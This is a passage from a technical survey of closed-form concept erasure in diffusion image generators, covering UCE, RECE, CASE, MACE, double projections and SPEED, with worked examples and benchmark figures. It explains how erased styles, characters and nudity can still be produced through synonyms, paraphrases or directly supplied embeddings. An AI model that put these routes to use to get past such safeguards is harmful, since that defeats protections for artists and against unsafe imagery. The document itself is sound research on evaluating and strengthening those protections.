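so the matrix sends no nonzero vector to zero, and the inverse exists.

If the developer lists no other preserved concepts, this version of UCE reduces to TIME. *Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) gives the preserved concepts and the general penalty separate weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, so a developer can protect a list of painters strongly without making the whole matrix harder to change. The paper also reports that, as a side effect, the general penalty spreads tiny changes over the entire matrix.

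Before applying the formula, the developer has to decide which embedding represents a concept of several tokens. UCE matches the last token of the target to the last token of the anchor. This is reasonable for "Vincent van Gogh", because most of the meaning is in the final word.

### Choosing an anchor

For a single target, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, write the change that UCE makes as

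$$W-W_{\text{old}}=(v^*-W_{\text{old}}c)\,c^\top N^{-1}$$

The anchor appears only in the bracket, through $v^*$. It determines the direction and overall size of the shift in values, while $c^\top N^{-1}$ determines how much of that shift each other word receives. A distant anchor therefore causes more damage to words that overlap with the target. An anchor identical to the target would change nothing, so it wouldn't erase the target.

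For painters, Gandikota and colleagues use "art" or an empty prompt as the replacement. For objects, where the choice is less obvious, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for suggestions and paired "church" with "temple", "golf ball" with "sphere", and "tench", a fish, with "cucumber". *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) has a stricter rule of using the immediate parent category or, if no parent is clear, something of the same kind but distinctly different. It replaces "a painting by" a named artist with "a painting".

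*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared several kinds of anchor and found that a closely related concept, such as "dog" for "English springer", preserved other concepts best. Unrelated anchors did about as well as an empty prompt, and a synonym barely changed the model. This broadly agrees with the formula. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) discusses methods that compute an anchor near the target in embedding space. These methods tend to change the weights less, but the computed anchor can converge on the target itself, which makes the erasure weak.

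### A worked example

Two dimensions are enough to work through the calculation by hand. Let $W_{\text{old}}$ be the identity matrix, so that in the base model every embedding is its own value. The target is $c=(1,0)$, the anchor is $a=(0,1)$, and the one preserved concept is $p=(0.6,0.8)$. These two listed embeddings, $c$ and $p$, already span the plane, so the inverse exists without a penalty. The two factors are

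$$v^*c^\top+pp^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\1.48&0.64\end{pmatrix},\qquad N=cc^\top+pp^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying the first by the inverse of the second gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\1.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\-0.75&2.125\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Value in the base model | Value in the edited model |
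|---|---|---|
| Target (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Preserved concept (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Near-synonym of the target (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.45, 0.95) |
| Anchor (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

The target now has the anchor's old value, and the preserved concept is unchanged, as required. The near-synonym equals $0.35c+0.75p$, and since $W$ is linear, its new value is $0.35a+0.75p$. Although it is similar to the target, it moves only 35% as far because it is even more similar to the preserved concept. A developer who also wants to suppress the synonym has to include it among the targets or find a better description of the target.

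The last row is more surprising because the value of the anchor, which was not listed as a preserved concept, has moved most of the way to the target's old value. In a real model, this might make a prompt for "art" produce something like a Van Gogh.

Preserving the anchor as well doesn't solve the problem, because that makes three requirements, and in two dimensions an edit can satisfy only two exactly. Least squares returns a compromise that satisfies none of them exactly. The target goes to (0.18, 0.82), the anchor to (0.24, 0.76), and the preserved concept, which was fine before, moves to (0.30, 1.10). With 768 dimensions an edit can satisfy far more requirements, but embeddings of related concepts overlap heavily, so the same conflict can arise. Some later methods confine the change to directions that the preserved concepts don't use, while Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal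 Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, rotate the matrix instead of adding to it.

### Why the target can remain reachable

The edited matrix in the example is invertible, so every value is still the output of some input. The target's old value, (1, 0), now comes from the input $(-\tfrac13,\tfrac43)$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1/3\\4/3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

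The edit has moved the target to a different address without deleting its value.

The toy case has only one matrix. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same embedding goes to 16 cross-attention layers, each with its own $W_K$ and $W_V$, so a single input would have to reproduce all 32 old outputs. If the developer's changes to the matrices had been unrelated to each other, we would have no reason to expect such an input to exist.

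UCE, however, changes them all in the same way. Because $v^*=W_{\text{old}}a$, we can take $W_{\text{old}}$ out of the solution, as Novello and Tonello do:

$$W=W_{\text{old}}A,\qquad A=\Big(\sum_{c\in E}ac^\top+\sum_{p\in P}pp^\top+\lambda I\Big)\Big(\sum_{c\in E}cc^\top+\sum_{p\in P}pp^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

$A$ depends only on embeddings and $\lambda$, so if the developer uses the same lists and penalty for every edit, $A$ is the same for the key and value matrices in every layer. The edited model is then equivalent to the base model with each prompt embedding multiplied by $A$ before it enters the denoising network. If $A$ is invertible, some input $x$ satisfies $Ax=c$, and therefore $Wx=W_{\text{old}}c$ in all 32 matrices. Because the rest of the network is unchanged, it would still generate the target when given $x$.

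This argument undermines any claim that such an edit prevents the target for every possible input. It is much weaker evidence that a prompt can produce the target, because the text encoder would have to produce $x$ from words, and there may be no prompt whose encoding comes close. However, a user who runs the model at home can supply embeddings directly.

The argument also depends on $A$ having an inverse of reasonable size. Suppose the developer in the example had used the preserved concept as the anchor. Without a penalty, $W$ would send both $c$ and $p$ to (0.6, 0.8). Every output would then lie on the line through the origin and that point, so no input could produce (1, 0). Adding a penalty of $\lambda=0.01$ makes $A$ invertible again, but the input needed to produce (1, 0) is about 37 times as long as the target's embedding. Preserving the anchor can therefore make the old value much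 harder to reach, but small changes to the formula don't remove the capability from the network.

### What UCE achieved in its original experiments

Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE in 2023 on four kinds of edit. For painting styles, they erased the styles of some of 1,000 artists in a single edit and preserved the rest. They generated pictures for 30,000 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. They reported the Fréchet distance from real pictures, the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, and LPIPS, which measures the visible difference between pictures that the base and edited models generate from the same prompt and starting noise.

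| Artists erased | CLIP score (higher is better) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is less change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

With up to 100 artists erased, the pictures remain about as realistic and still match their captions fairly well, although individual pictures change noticeably. With 500 erased, the model is badly damaged. But each additional artist erased also meant one fewer preserved, so it's unclear from the table how much of the damage comes from erasing more artists and how much from preserving fewer. In another experiment, Gandikota and colleagues always erased 10 artists and varied the number they preserved. Artists on neither list were almost unaffected once at least 500 others were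 preserved.

These figures measure the side effects of style erasure. The evidence that the styles were gone was mainly sample pictures. Zhang and colleagues later used CLIP to classify pictures after erasing the style of each of five painters. Recognition of the erased painter fell from 79.5% to 14.5% on average, but it fell to 7% for Van Gogh and only to 30% for Picasso. Recognition of painters whose styles were not erased dropped by about one percentage point.

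Gandikota and colleagues repeated the ten-class object test they had used for ESD-u, with 500 pictures per class and no list of preserved concepts. Recognition of the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on average, compared with 12.6% for ESD-u. For churches it fell to 8.4%, and for garbage trucks to 14.8%. Recognition of the other nine classes rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%, whereas it had dropped sharply with ESD-u. Some of this advantage may come from editing cross-attention rather than from the closed-form solution, because ESD-x has a similar advantage over ESD-u. Erasing all ten classes together reduced recognition to 4.0% and gave a CLIP score of 31.02.

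Results for unsafe content were weaker. Gandikota and colleagues mapped "nudity" to the empty prompt and ran the edited model on the same 4,703 prompts they had used to test ESD. A detector flagged 49% fewer pictures than for the base model, compared with 64% fewer for ESD-u. UCE changed ordinary pictures less, with an LPIPS of 0.12 against 0.23. About half of the flagged output probably remained because many prompts can lead to such pictures without containing the word "nudity", and the edit affects those prompts only as far as their embeddings overlap with the word's embedding.

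The fourth kind of edit, debiasing, doesn't replace a concept but adjusts it. For "doctor", the new value is

$$v^*=W_{\text{old}}\,(c+\alpha_1a_1+\dots+\alpha_k a_k)$$

where each $a_i$ is here the embedding of an attribute such as "female", and $\alpha_i$ sets how strongly the edit promotes it. No formula provides the right $\alpha_i$. UCE therefore generates test pictures, classifies them with CLIP, adjusts the numbers and repeats. Once a profession is within five percentage points of the desired ratio, it goes on the preserved list, so that later edits disturb it less.

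Gandikota and colleagues tested this on 35 professions, with 250 pictures of each. They measured the gap between the actual and desired proportions as a fraction of the desired one, so zero means equal numbers of men and women. The average gap fell from 0.67 to 0.22. TIME reached 0.44, or 0.31 with UCE's preservation term added. The edit failed for some professions, such as counsellors, who were almost balanced in the base model at 0.06 but ended at 0.40.

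A combined edit erased 100 artists, debiased the 35 professions and suppressed nudity. The gap for professions was 0.27, slightly worse than with debiasing alone, but flagged pictures fell by 58% rather than 49%.

### How the results have held up

Zhang and colleagues repeated the object test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a stricter way of counting. The original classifier treated "cassette player" and "tape player" as different classes, so it recognised only 15.6% of the base model's cassette players. After they merged such labels, the figure was 78%. On their measure, UCE reduced recognition of the erased object from 85.9% to 7.8% on average. It also reduced recognition of other objects by 6.7 points, so the edit no longer appeared free of side effects. UCE still removed most objects and did less harm to the others than ESD, which reduced their recognition by 19.5 points.

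Most of the remaining recognition came from golf balls, still recognized at a rate of 56%, and cassette players, at 12%, because UCE edits only the last token. Changing "ball" to "sphere" leaves "golf" unchanged, and a golf sphere looks very much like a golf ball. Zhang and colleagues reported that editing every token in the phrase reduced recognition of cassette players from 12% to 2%.

Larger models are harder to edit. Novello and Tonello used UCE to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion XL, but CLIP still recognised the style in 86% of pictures, compared with 100% before the edit. They attribute this to the growth of the key and value matrices, from 19 million parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 340 million, which may spread information about a concept more widely. Size is only part of the explanation, because the formula can map an embedding to its anchor's value in a matrix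 of any size. Tokens that the edit doesn't list may also contribute. Their own method, which forces most entries of the edited matrices to zero, reduced recognition of Van Gogh's style to 72%, but it also reduced recognition of Picasso's, which they had not tried to erase, from 100% to 58%.

Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off across closed-form methods in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*. Weak edits leave traces of the concept, and strong edits degrade the pictures. The distortions also accumulate when a developer applies one edit after another, which matters in practice because requests from painters are unlikely to arrive all at once.

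## Describing the capability to be suppressed

The formulas in the previous section act on embeddings, so a developer who wants to suppress Van Gogh's style first has to describe it as a list of vectors. Developers usually describe it by his name, which UCE represents by the embedding $c$ of its last token. The edit affects other words only as far as their embeddings overlap with $c$, so a prompt that describes the style without naming him may still produce it.

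### From a name to vectors

Even when a prompt contains the name, other tokens also carry its meaning. In CLIP's text encoder, each token absorbs information from the tokens before it, so every token after "puppy", including the marker that ends the text, contains some information about puppies. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end marker, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy.

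MACE, the erasure method developed by Lu, Wang and colleagues, begins with a closed-form edit to the words around the target's name. It uses UCE's objective to give each of these words the value it would have if a generic term replaced the name. MACE then fine-tunes a LoRA for each target to lower the attention weights between the name itself and the image regions that show the target. When the researchers erased 100 celebrities, the closed-form step alone reduced recognition of them only from 96% to 68%. The full method reduced it to 4%, while recognition of 100 other celebrities fell from 94% to 85%.

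### What a name misses

The simplest way to get around the erasure of a name is to use a synonym. Lu, Wang and colleagues erased ten everyday classes, one per model, then prompted each model with the class name and three synonyms, and used CLIP to classify the images.

| Model | Target recognised, by name | Target recognised, by synonym | Other classes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 98.6% | 83.6% | 98.6% |
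| UCE | 13.5% | 23.2% | 98.5% |
| ESD-u | 18.3% | 16.3% | 86.8% |
| MACE | 8.5% | 10.5% | 97.4% |

The averages hide large differences between classes. After UCE erased automobiles, CLIP recognised them in 4.7% of pictures when the prompt used the class name and 37.3% when it used a synonym. For cats, the figures were 2.4% and 2.6%. ESD-u, which trains the layers outside cross-attention, did slightly better on synonyms than on names but harmed other classes much more.

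An erased concept is harder to suppress when the prompt paraphrases it. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) tested ten erased object classes with descriptions written by ChatGPT, such as "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies" for an airplane. After erasure with MACE, the target still appeared in 0.4% of pictures from simple prompts and 13.8% from paraphrases. *Semantic Surgery*'s own method reduced the figure for paraphrases to 2.0%, but it alters the prompt's embedding before generation starts, so people who run the model themselves can skip that step.

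The effect of fine-tuning on one form of prompt can also carry over to others. Zheng and colleagues trained models to replace cats with dogs, then tested prompts with different wording and structure. On the newer generator Z-Image, their method produced fewer cats than any other method tested, and on Stable Diffusion 1.4 it tied for the fewest.

A prompt can also evoke a concept without naming it. In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) used UCE to erase the video game character Mario, and a vision-language model rated how closely the resulting images resembled him on a scale from 0 to 100. Images from simple prompts with his name averaged 9.6, while images from prompts that described a stocky plumber with a moustache, a red hat and blue overalls averaged 77.3.

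A closed-form edit has particular trouble with prompts that describe a concept through a combination of ordinary words, because $W_K$ and $W_V$ process one token at a time. Each of the words "plumber", "moustache" and "overalls" is harmless on its own, and its embedding carries only part of the combination. Much of the combining happens later in the denoising network, in parts that the edit does not change.

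### RECE: computing what the edit missed

Instead of asking the developer to think of every alternative, RECE, the method of Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, calculates one. It starts with an ordinary UCE edit. It then looks for an embedding $c'$ that makes the edited matrices produce what the target $c$ produced in the base model:

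$$\min_{c'}\;\sum_i\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert_2^2+\mu\lVert c'\rVert_2^2$$

The sum runs over all the key and value matrices, and $\mu$ sets a penalty on long embeddings. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c'=\Big(\mu I+\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)c$$

RECE treats $c'$ as a new target and maps it to the anchor with UCE's formula, starting from the matrices it has just edited. It then derives another embedding from the newly edited matrices and repeats the edit.

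In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, $\mu=0$ gives $c'=(-\tfrac13,\tfrac43)$, the same input that recovered the target's old value. With $\mu=0.1$, $c'$ is the shorter vector $(-0.26,\,1.12)$. The edited matrix maps it to $(0.84,\,0.03)$, still close to the target's old value of $(1,0)$.

The penalty is meant to protect the rest of the model. Without it, erasing $c'$ badly damaged unrelated pictures. Gong and colleagues prove that erasing a zero vector would change nothing, and argue from this that $c'$ should be close to zero. The proof doesn't show that a shorter embedding always does less harm, but the experimental support is better. As $\mu$ rose from 0 to 1, pictures for ordinary captions matched their captions better and stayed closer to the base model's, and the erasure didn't consistently weaken.

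It is possible to work out where $c'$ lies. For one target $c$ and its anchor $a$, the matrix $A$ from the previous section, which sums up a UCE edit, turns each embedding $x$ into

$$Ax=x+s(x)\,(a-c),\qquad s(x)=c^\top N^{-1}x$$

where $N$ is again the matrix of overlaps. If $A$ has an inverse and there is no penalty, RECE's solution satisfies $Ac'=c$, and therefore

$$c'=c+s(c')\,(c-a)$$

So $c'$ lies on the straight line through the target and the anchor. Later rounds with the same anchor stay on that line unless the penalty pulls the solution off it. RECE therefore bases its further edits on the same two embeddings. It doesn't find paraphrases that evoke Van Gogh, such as "a swirling night sky over a village", and these change only if they overlap enough with those embeddings.

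RECE changes the same matrices as UCE, which hold 2.23% of the denoising network's parameters. It took 3.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE and about an hour for ESD. On the ten-class object test, recognition of the erased object averaged 0.3%, compared with 2.6% for UCE. Gong and colleagues ran a single extra round, and only for the five classes that UCE hadn't already reduced to zero. Average recognition of other classes fell slightly, from 79.8% to 78.5%. Most of that loss came from the model edited to erase garbage trucks, in which recognition of garbage trucks fell from 14.8% to zero and recognition of the other nine classes fell from 78.7% to 65.4%.

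The prompts in the object test name each object, so the test can't measure how many paraphrases RECE catches. The 4,703 prompts for unsafe content are more informative, since many lead to nudity without containing the word. A detector found 646 exposed body parts in the base model's pictures, 186 after UCE and 66 after three rounds of RECE. The Fréchet distance between the edited and base models' ordinary pictures rose from 1.8 with UCE to 2.8 with RECE. Gong and colleagues chose the number of rounds by generating a picture from each derived embedding. The first three embeddings still produced nudity and the next two didn't, so erasing those two would have damaged the model for no benefit.

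RECE's description also inherits the original word's associations. In 60 pictures the base model generated from "nudity" alone, the detector found 89 female body parts and one male body part. On the larger set of prompts, RECE reduced female ones from 204 to 8, but male ones only from 56 to 10.

### CASE: describing a concept by its activations

An embedding describes the prompt, but the same prompt has different effects at different stages of generation. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) presents Cross-Attention Subspace Erasure (CASE), which describes the target by the activations (outputs) of the cross-attention layers. These depend on the unfinished image as well as the text. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, which appears to describe an earlier version of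 the method, argues that activations represent what the model is about to draw, and so generalise better to paraphrases.

CASE starts with six short prompts for the target, such as "painting by Van Gogh" and "style of Van Gogh". It runs the base model on each prompt from 10 random starting points for 10 denoising steps, and at every step it averages each layer's activations over the image. That gives 600 vectors per layer. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions in which these vectors are largest, and CASE keeps enough of these directions to account for 95% of the total. The kept directions span the layer's target subspace. Applying the same procedure to 54 prompts for nine other concepts gives a preserved subspace.

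Let $P_F$ be the matrix that projects a vector onto the target subspace and $P_R$ the one that projects it onto the preserved subspace. For each layer, CASE computes

$$E=I-P_F(I-P_R)$$

and replaces $W_K$ with $EW_K$ and $W_V$ with $EW_V$. If a vector lies in the preserved subspace, $(I-P_R)$ sends it to zero, so $E$ leaves it unchanged. If it lies in the target subspace and at right angles to the preserved one, $E$ removes it completely.

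The earlier argument that one altered embedding could undo the whole edit relies on UCE in effect changing the embeddings in the same way for every layer, before they reach the matrices. It doesn't apply to CASE, which changes the matrices' outputs, and does so differently in each layer. However, the reasoning behind CASE is clearer for values than for keys, because activations are weighted averages of values. Keys belong to a separate space, and it isn't obvious why the same directions should matter there.

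Moon and colleagues compared the two kinds of description by building one subspace from text embeddings and another from activations, using the same six prompts for both. For each subspace, they trained a simple classifier to separate the target's prompts from those for the nine other concepts, then tested it on unseen, more natural prompts for the target. The text-based classifier recognised 12.0% of them on average, and the activation-based one 65.8%. The number of vectors explains little of the gap, because an activation subspace built from only six vectors still reached 64.3%.

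This measure, called recall, ignores false alarms, so a classifier that accepted every prompt would score 100%. Moon and colleagues also tested the descriptions inside the edit, which is better evidence. Detectors found the target in 13.9% of the edited models' pictures when the edit used activations and in 39.2% when it used text embeddings. Preservation of other concepts was almost the same, at 60.6% and 61.3%. The activations had to be collected over several steps, because using a single step left the target in 74.1% of pictures.

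The main comparison used ten targets, with 10,000 varied prompts for each. The table gives the share of pictures in which a detector found the target, and the share in which it found other concepts from the same category when a prompt asked for them. Nudity has no other concepts in its category, so its second measure uses concepts with similar text embeddings.

| Category | Target: base | Target: UCE | Target: CASE | Others: base | Others: UCE | Others: CASE |
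|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting styles | 65.5% | 37.2% | 20.7% | 63.6% | 14.0% | 60.1% |
| Characters | 85.5% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 66.3% | 48.2% | 59.8% |
| Celebrities | 68.5% | 0.2% | 10.2% | 62.1% | 47.4% | 60.7% |
| Nudity | 37.7% | 19.6% | 1.6% | 60.9% | 57.1% | 40.2% |

UCE suppressed characters and celebrities more thoroughly, but CASE preserved their neighbours better. For painting styles, CASE did better on both measures. UCE's figure of 14.0% for other painters is surprising, because Zhang and colleagues found that UCE reduced recognition of other painters by only about one percentage point. The two teams used different prompts and detectors, and may have set UCE up differently, so the size of CASE's advantage is uncertain.

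UCE's 1.1% for characters also looks hard to reconcile with Mario's 77.3 out of 100. The most likely explanation is that most of the 10,000 prompts, though varied, still contain the character's name. If so, CASE's results are better evidence about new phrasings that include the name than about prompts that omit it.

Moon and colleagues also tried the two descriptions on the larger models SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. Edits based on text embeddings suppressed little under most settings, while edits based on activations suppressed considerably more.

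### Many contexts in place of one keyword

Pham and colleagues also describe the capability in words, but they use more of them, in a method they call diversified unlearning. To make a model forget the actor Henry Cavill, they fine-tune it on pairs such as "Henry Cavill waving" and the same phrase with a neutral anchor in place of his name, rather than on the name and anchor alone. Because "waving" appears in both phrases, the training doesn't push the model to change how it depicts waving.

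It worked well with ESD. Across ten erased celebrities, the average resemblance score fell from 11.8 to 5.5, while the score for celebrities the model should still draw rose from 31.7 to 46.2.

UCE needs a different version, because mapping whole phrases to an anchor would erase the contexts too. Pham and colleagues instead mix the embedding of each target token with embeddings $z_j$ of $n$ related phrases, such as "a man" and "an actor", and add those phrases to the preserved list:

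$$\tilde c=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\alpha c+(1-\alpha)z_j\big),\qquad \alpha=0.999$$

The results were mixed.

| Test | UCE | UCE with contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten erased celebrities, resemblance (lower is better) | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Other celebrities, resemblance (higher is better) | 31.4 | 24.4 |
| Mario, all prompts (lower is better) | 21.8 | 26.6 |
| Mario, prompts that never name him (lower is better) | 77.3 | 84.6 |
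| Exposed body parts detected (lower is better) | 253 | 196 |

The method was meant to help with indirect prompts, but for Mario it made the results on them worse. The formula may explain why the method doesn't widen the description much. Averaging over the contexts gives $\alpha c+(1-\alpha)\bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the mean of the context embeddings. This is a single vector however many contexts the developer supplies, and 99.9% of the weight is on the original target, $c$.

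A control experiment also gave no sign that the meaning of the contexts was responsible for the improvement in erasure. When Pham and colleagues mixed in random noise instead of contexts, the score for erased celebrities was almost identical, at 2.9, and the score for other celebrities rose to 37.0, higher than with either version in the table. They caution against generalising from this one experiment.

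### The cost of a wider description

A developer could add more prompts to the list of things to erase. Pham and colleagues tried this with ESD on five objects. The share of pictures in which a classifier's top five guesses left out the erased object rose from 75% to 96%. But for objects the model should still draw, the share with the correct object in the top five fell from 63% to 48%. The extra prompts also describe scenery, which the training suppresses too.

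Pairing each context with itself reduced this damage. Erasure reached 82%, and recognition of the other objects rose to 91%. But on the simplest prompts, erasure fell from 93% to 69%. A long description of a scene can draw attention away from the object in it, so training on such descriptions may teach the model less about the object's plain name. Pham and colleagues saw a similar effect with Henry Cavill, where moderately detailed contexts worked better than elaborate ones.

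Giving the contexts more weight in UCE made erasure slightly more effective but made the model much worse at depicting other celebrities. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.999 to 0.8 reduced the resemblance score for erased celebrities from 2.8 to 2.5, but it also reduced the score for the others from 24.4 to 10.1.

Pictures can describe things that words miss, but *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that erasure methods guided by reference images may also suppress unrelated concepts with a similar shape or pose. Text descriptions have the same problem. To block every description of Mario, for example, a developer would have to change how the model responds to plumbers, moustaches and red hats, and a user who wants a picture of an ordinary plumber would notice.

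Activations seem to ease this conflict. Moon and colleagues erased the character Pikachu, describing it with 6 to 50 natural prompts. With text embeddings, adding prompts strengthened suppression but harmed other characters. With activations, a few prompts were enough for strong suppression, and adding more improved preservation, perhaps because features that appear in only a few pictures count for less in a larger sample.

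CASE still relies on the developer to specify what to keep. Without any preserved prompts, it suppressed Pikachu almost completely but also removed much of the model's ability to draw other characters. Preservation improved as Moon and colleagues added prompts, and mostly levelled off at around 54 prompts. They list this dependence as a limitation because it is hard to choose what to preserve when the target has many closely related concepts.

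## Protecting the model's other capabilities

A developer who erases Van Gogh's style usually wants Monet's to stay as it was. Harm to anything other than the target is called collateral damage, and for a closed-form edit it is partly predictable. With a single target $c$, UCE shifts every value along the same direction, so Zhang and colleagues can compare the shift for a preserved concept $p$ with the shift for the target:

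$$\frac{\lVert (W-W_{\text{old}})\,p\rVert}{\lVert (W-W_{\text{old}})\,c\rVert}=\frac{|c^\top N^{-1}p|}{c^\top N^{-1}c}$$

$N$ is again the matrix of overlaps among the listed embeddings. In the earlier two-dimensional example, this ratio was zero until the anchor also had to stay in place. It then rose to 0.30/0.82, so the preserved concept moved 37% as far as the target.

As with TIME, the shifts add up over many targets, especially if they point in similar directions. They probably do when a developer replaces 100 celebrities with "a person". In *SPEED*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used UCE to erase 10, 50 or 100 celebrities, then ran a celebrity detector on pictures of 100 others. The detector recognised these others in 89.7% of the base model's pictures, but in 71.2%, 31.9% and 20.9% of those from the three edited models.

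### Measuring collateral damage

Recognition rates show whether a classifier still finds a church in a picture of a church, but not whether editing changed how the church looks. The Fréchet distance between the base and edited models' pictures captures such changes. It also depends on the number of pictures and the sampler, so distances reported in different papers are rarely comparable.

Tests on general captions can miss damage to concepts similar to the erased one. When Li and colleagues erased Snoopy with MACE, the CLIP score for 1,000 ordinary captions fell only from 26.5 to 26.1. But the Fréchet distance between the edited model's pictures of Mickey Mouse and the base model's was 106, compared with 25 for UCE.

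*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny et al., 2026) therefore measures preservation separately for related and unrelated concepts. Neighbour preservation is the recognition rate of related concepts after the edit, as a percentage of the rate before it. When the target is horses, the neighbours include donkeys and zebras. Control preservation is the same measure for unrelated concepts such as cactuses. Averaged over five targets, RECE's control preservation was 93.5%, but its neighbour preservation was only 56.1%.

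A single score for erasure and preservation should be low if either is poor. Li and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the rate at which the detector fails to recognise the erased celebrities and the rate at which it recognises the others. After UCE erased 100 celebrities, the detector recognised none of them, but the combined score was only 34.6% because it also recognised few of the others.

### What a plain projection removes

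UCE moves the target's old value to a different input. A developer who wants to make that value unreachable could instead delete the target's direction from the embeddings before they enter the matrix. If $c$ has length one, the edit is

$$W=W_{\text{old}}\,(I-cc^\top)$$

In the two-dimensional example, $W_{\text{old}}$ is the identity matrix, the target is $c=(1,0)$ and the preserved concept is $p=(0.6,0.8)$. This gives

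$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wc=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wp=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Every output now has zero as its first coordinate, so no input can produce the target's old value, $(1,0)$. But the projection has also removed everything $p$ had in common with the target, so the preserved concept's value is a fifth shorter and points 37 degrees away from its original direction.

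A slanted projection can avoid this particular damage:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The slanted projection sends the target to zero, leaves $p$ unchanged, and still makes $(1,0)$ unreachable. However, every output is now a multiple of $p$, so a second concept meant to be preserved, such as $(0,1)$, moves to $(0.75,1)$. No other slant could leave both concepts unchanged.

The same conflict arises in 768 dimensions. To make an old value unreachable by any input, an edit to the embeddings must remove at least one dimension. The developer can then preserve at most 767 independent embeddings exactly, and any embedding with a component in the removed direction changes. Preserving embeddings exactly can also prevent erasure. If the target's embedding is a weighted sum of preserved embeddings, its value is the same weighted sum of their values, so an edit that keeps those values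 also keeps the target's.

### Confining the edit to unused directions

UCE treats preservation as one goal among several and accepts some error on it. Zhang and colleagues' double projections method makes preservation a strict condition: the change $\Delta W=W-W_{\text{old}}$ must send every preserved embedding to zero. Let $c_\perp$ be the part of the target's embedding at right angles to all the preserved ones. For one target with anchor $a$, the smallest change that meets the condition and moves the target all the way to the anchor's value is

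$$\Delta W=\frac{W_{\text{old}}(a-c)\,c_\perp^\top}{\lVert c_\perp\rVert^2}$$

The edit doesn't change the value for a preserved concept $p$, because $c_\perp^\top p=0$. The target concept $c$ satisfies $c_\perp^\top c=\lVert c_\perp\rVert^2$, so the fraction cancels and its value changes by exactly $W_{\text{old}}(a-c)$.

The projection that finds $c_\perp$ protects the other concepts, and the method's other projection chooses the anchor. The developer lists several safe concepts, and the method picks the weighted sum of them that is closest to the target, which keeps the shift small. In the main object tests, Zhang and colleagues instead gave each target a single fixed anchor, so the good results there come from the strict condition.

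In the two-dimensional example, this formula returns the same matrix as UCE because both requirements can be met exactly. The two methods differ once the anchor must also stay unchanged. UCE then meets all three requirements only approximately, while the strict method can't edit anything because it has no unused direction left.

The formula also makes a larger change to the matrix when the preserved list contains concepts closely related to the target. If $c_\perp$ is a tenth as long as $c$, the change is ten times as large as it would be with no preserved concepts. This larger change doesn't affect words on the list, but it may affect other words.

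On Stable Diffusion 1.4, double projections reduced recognition of the erased object to 0.8%, compared with 7.8% for UCE. Recognition of other objects fell by 2.4 percentage points with double projections and 6.7 with UCE. Editing every token of "cassette player" narrowed the gap in erasure, but recognition of other objects fell by 16.2 points with UCE, compared with 3.3 with double projections. The two methods differed only slightly on painting styles, where UCE already did little harm.

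Preservation falls short even though the condition is exact, because the formula protects the embedding that "church" has on the developer's list. In "an image of a church", the word has a slightly different embedding because of its position and the words around it. Zhang and colleagues avoided this on FLUX, an earlier Black Forest Labs model, by editing the embedding layers, before position and context affect the embedding. Recognition of the erased object fell from 90.6% to 1.0%, compared with 23.9% for UCE. Recognition of other objects fell by 0.6 points, compared with 2.2 for UCE, and their pictures stayed closer to the originals, with an average LPIPS of 0.058 compared with 0.118. When the target was tench, though, UCE changed the other pictures less.

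### SPEED and the problem of long lists

SPEED, Li and colleagues' method, imposes the same strict condition but is designed for many targets. The directions at right angles to every preserved embedding form the null space of the preserved concepts. With $C_P$ for the matrix whose columns are the preserved embeddings, its dimension is

$$768-\operatorname{rank}(C_P)$$

Each independent concept added to the list therefore leaves one fewer direction for the edit. A developer with a long list might let the edit use directions that the preserved concepts use only slightly, but this reintroduces errors on those concepts.

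SPEED begins by shortening the list. It calculates the edit that the developer would make with no preserved concepts, $\Delta W_{\text{erase}}$, and measures how far this edit would move each candidate:

$$\lVert\Delta W_{\text{erase}}\,p\rVert^2$$

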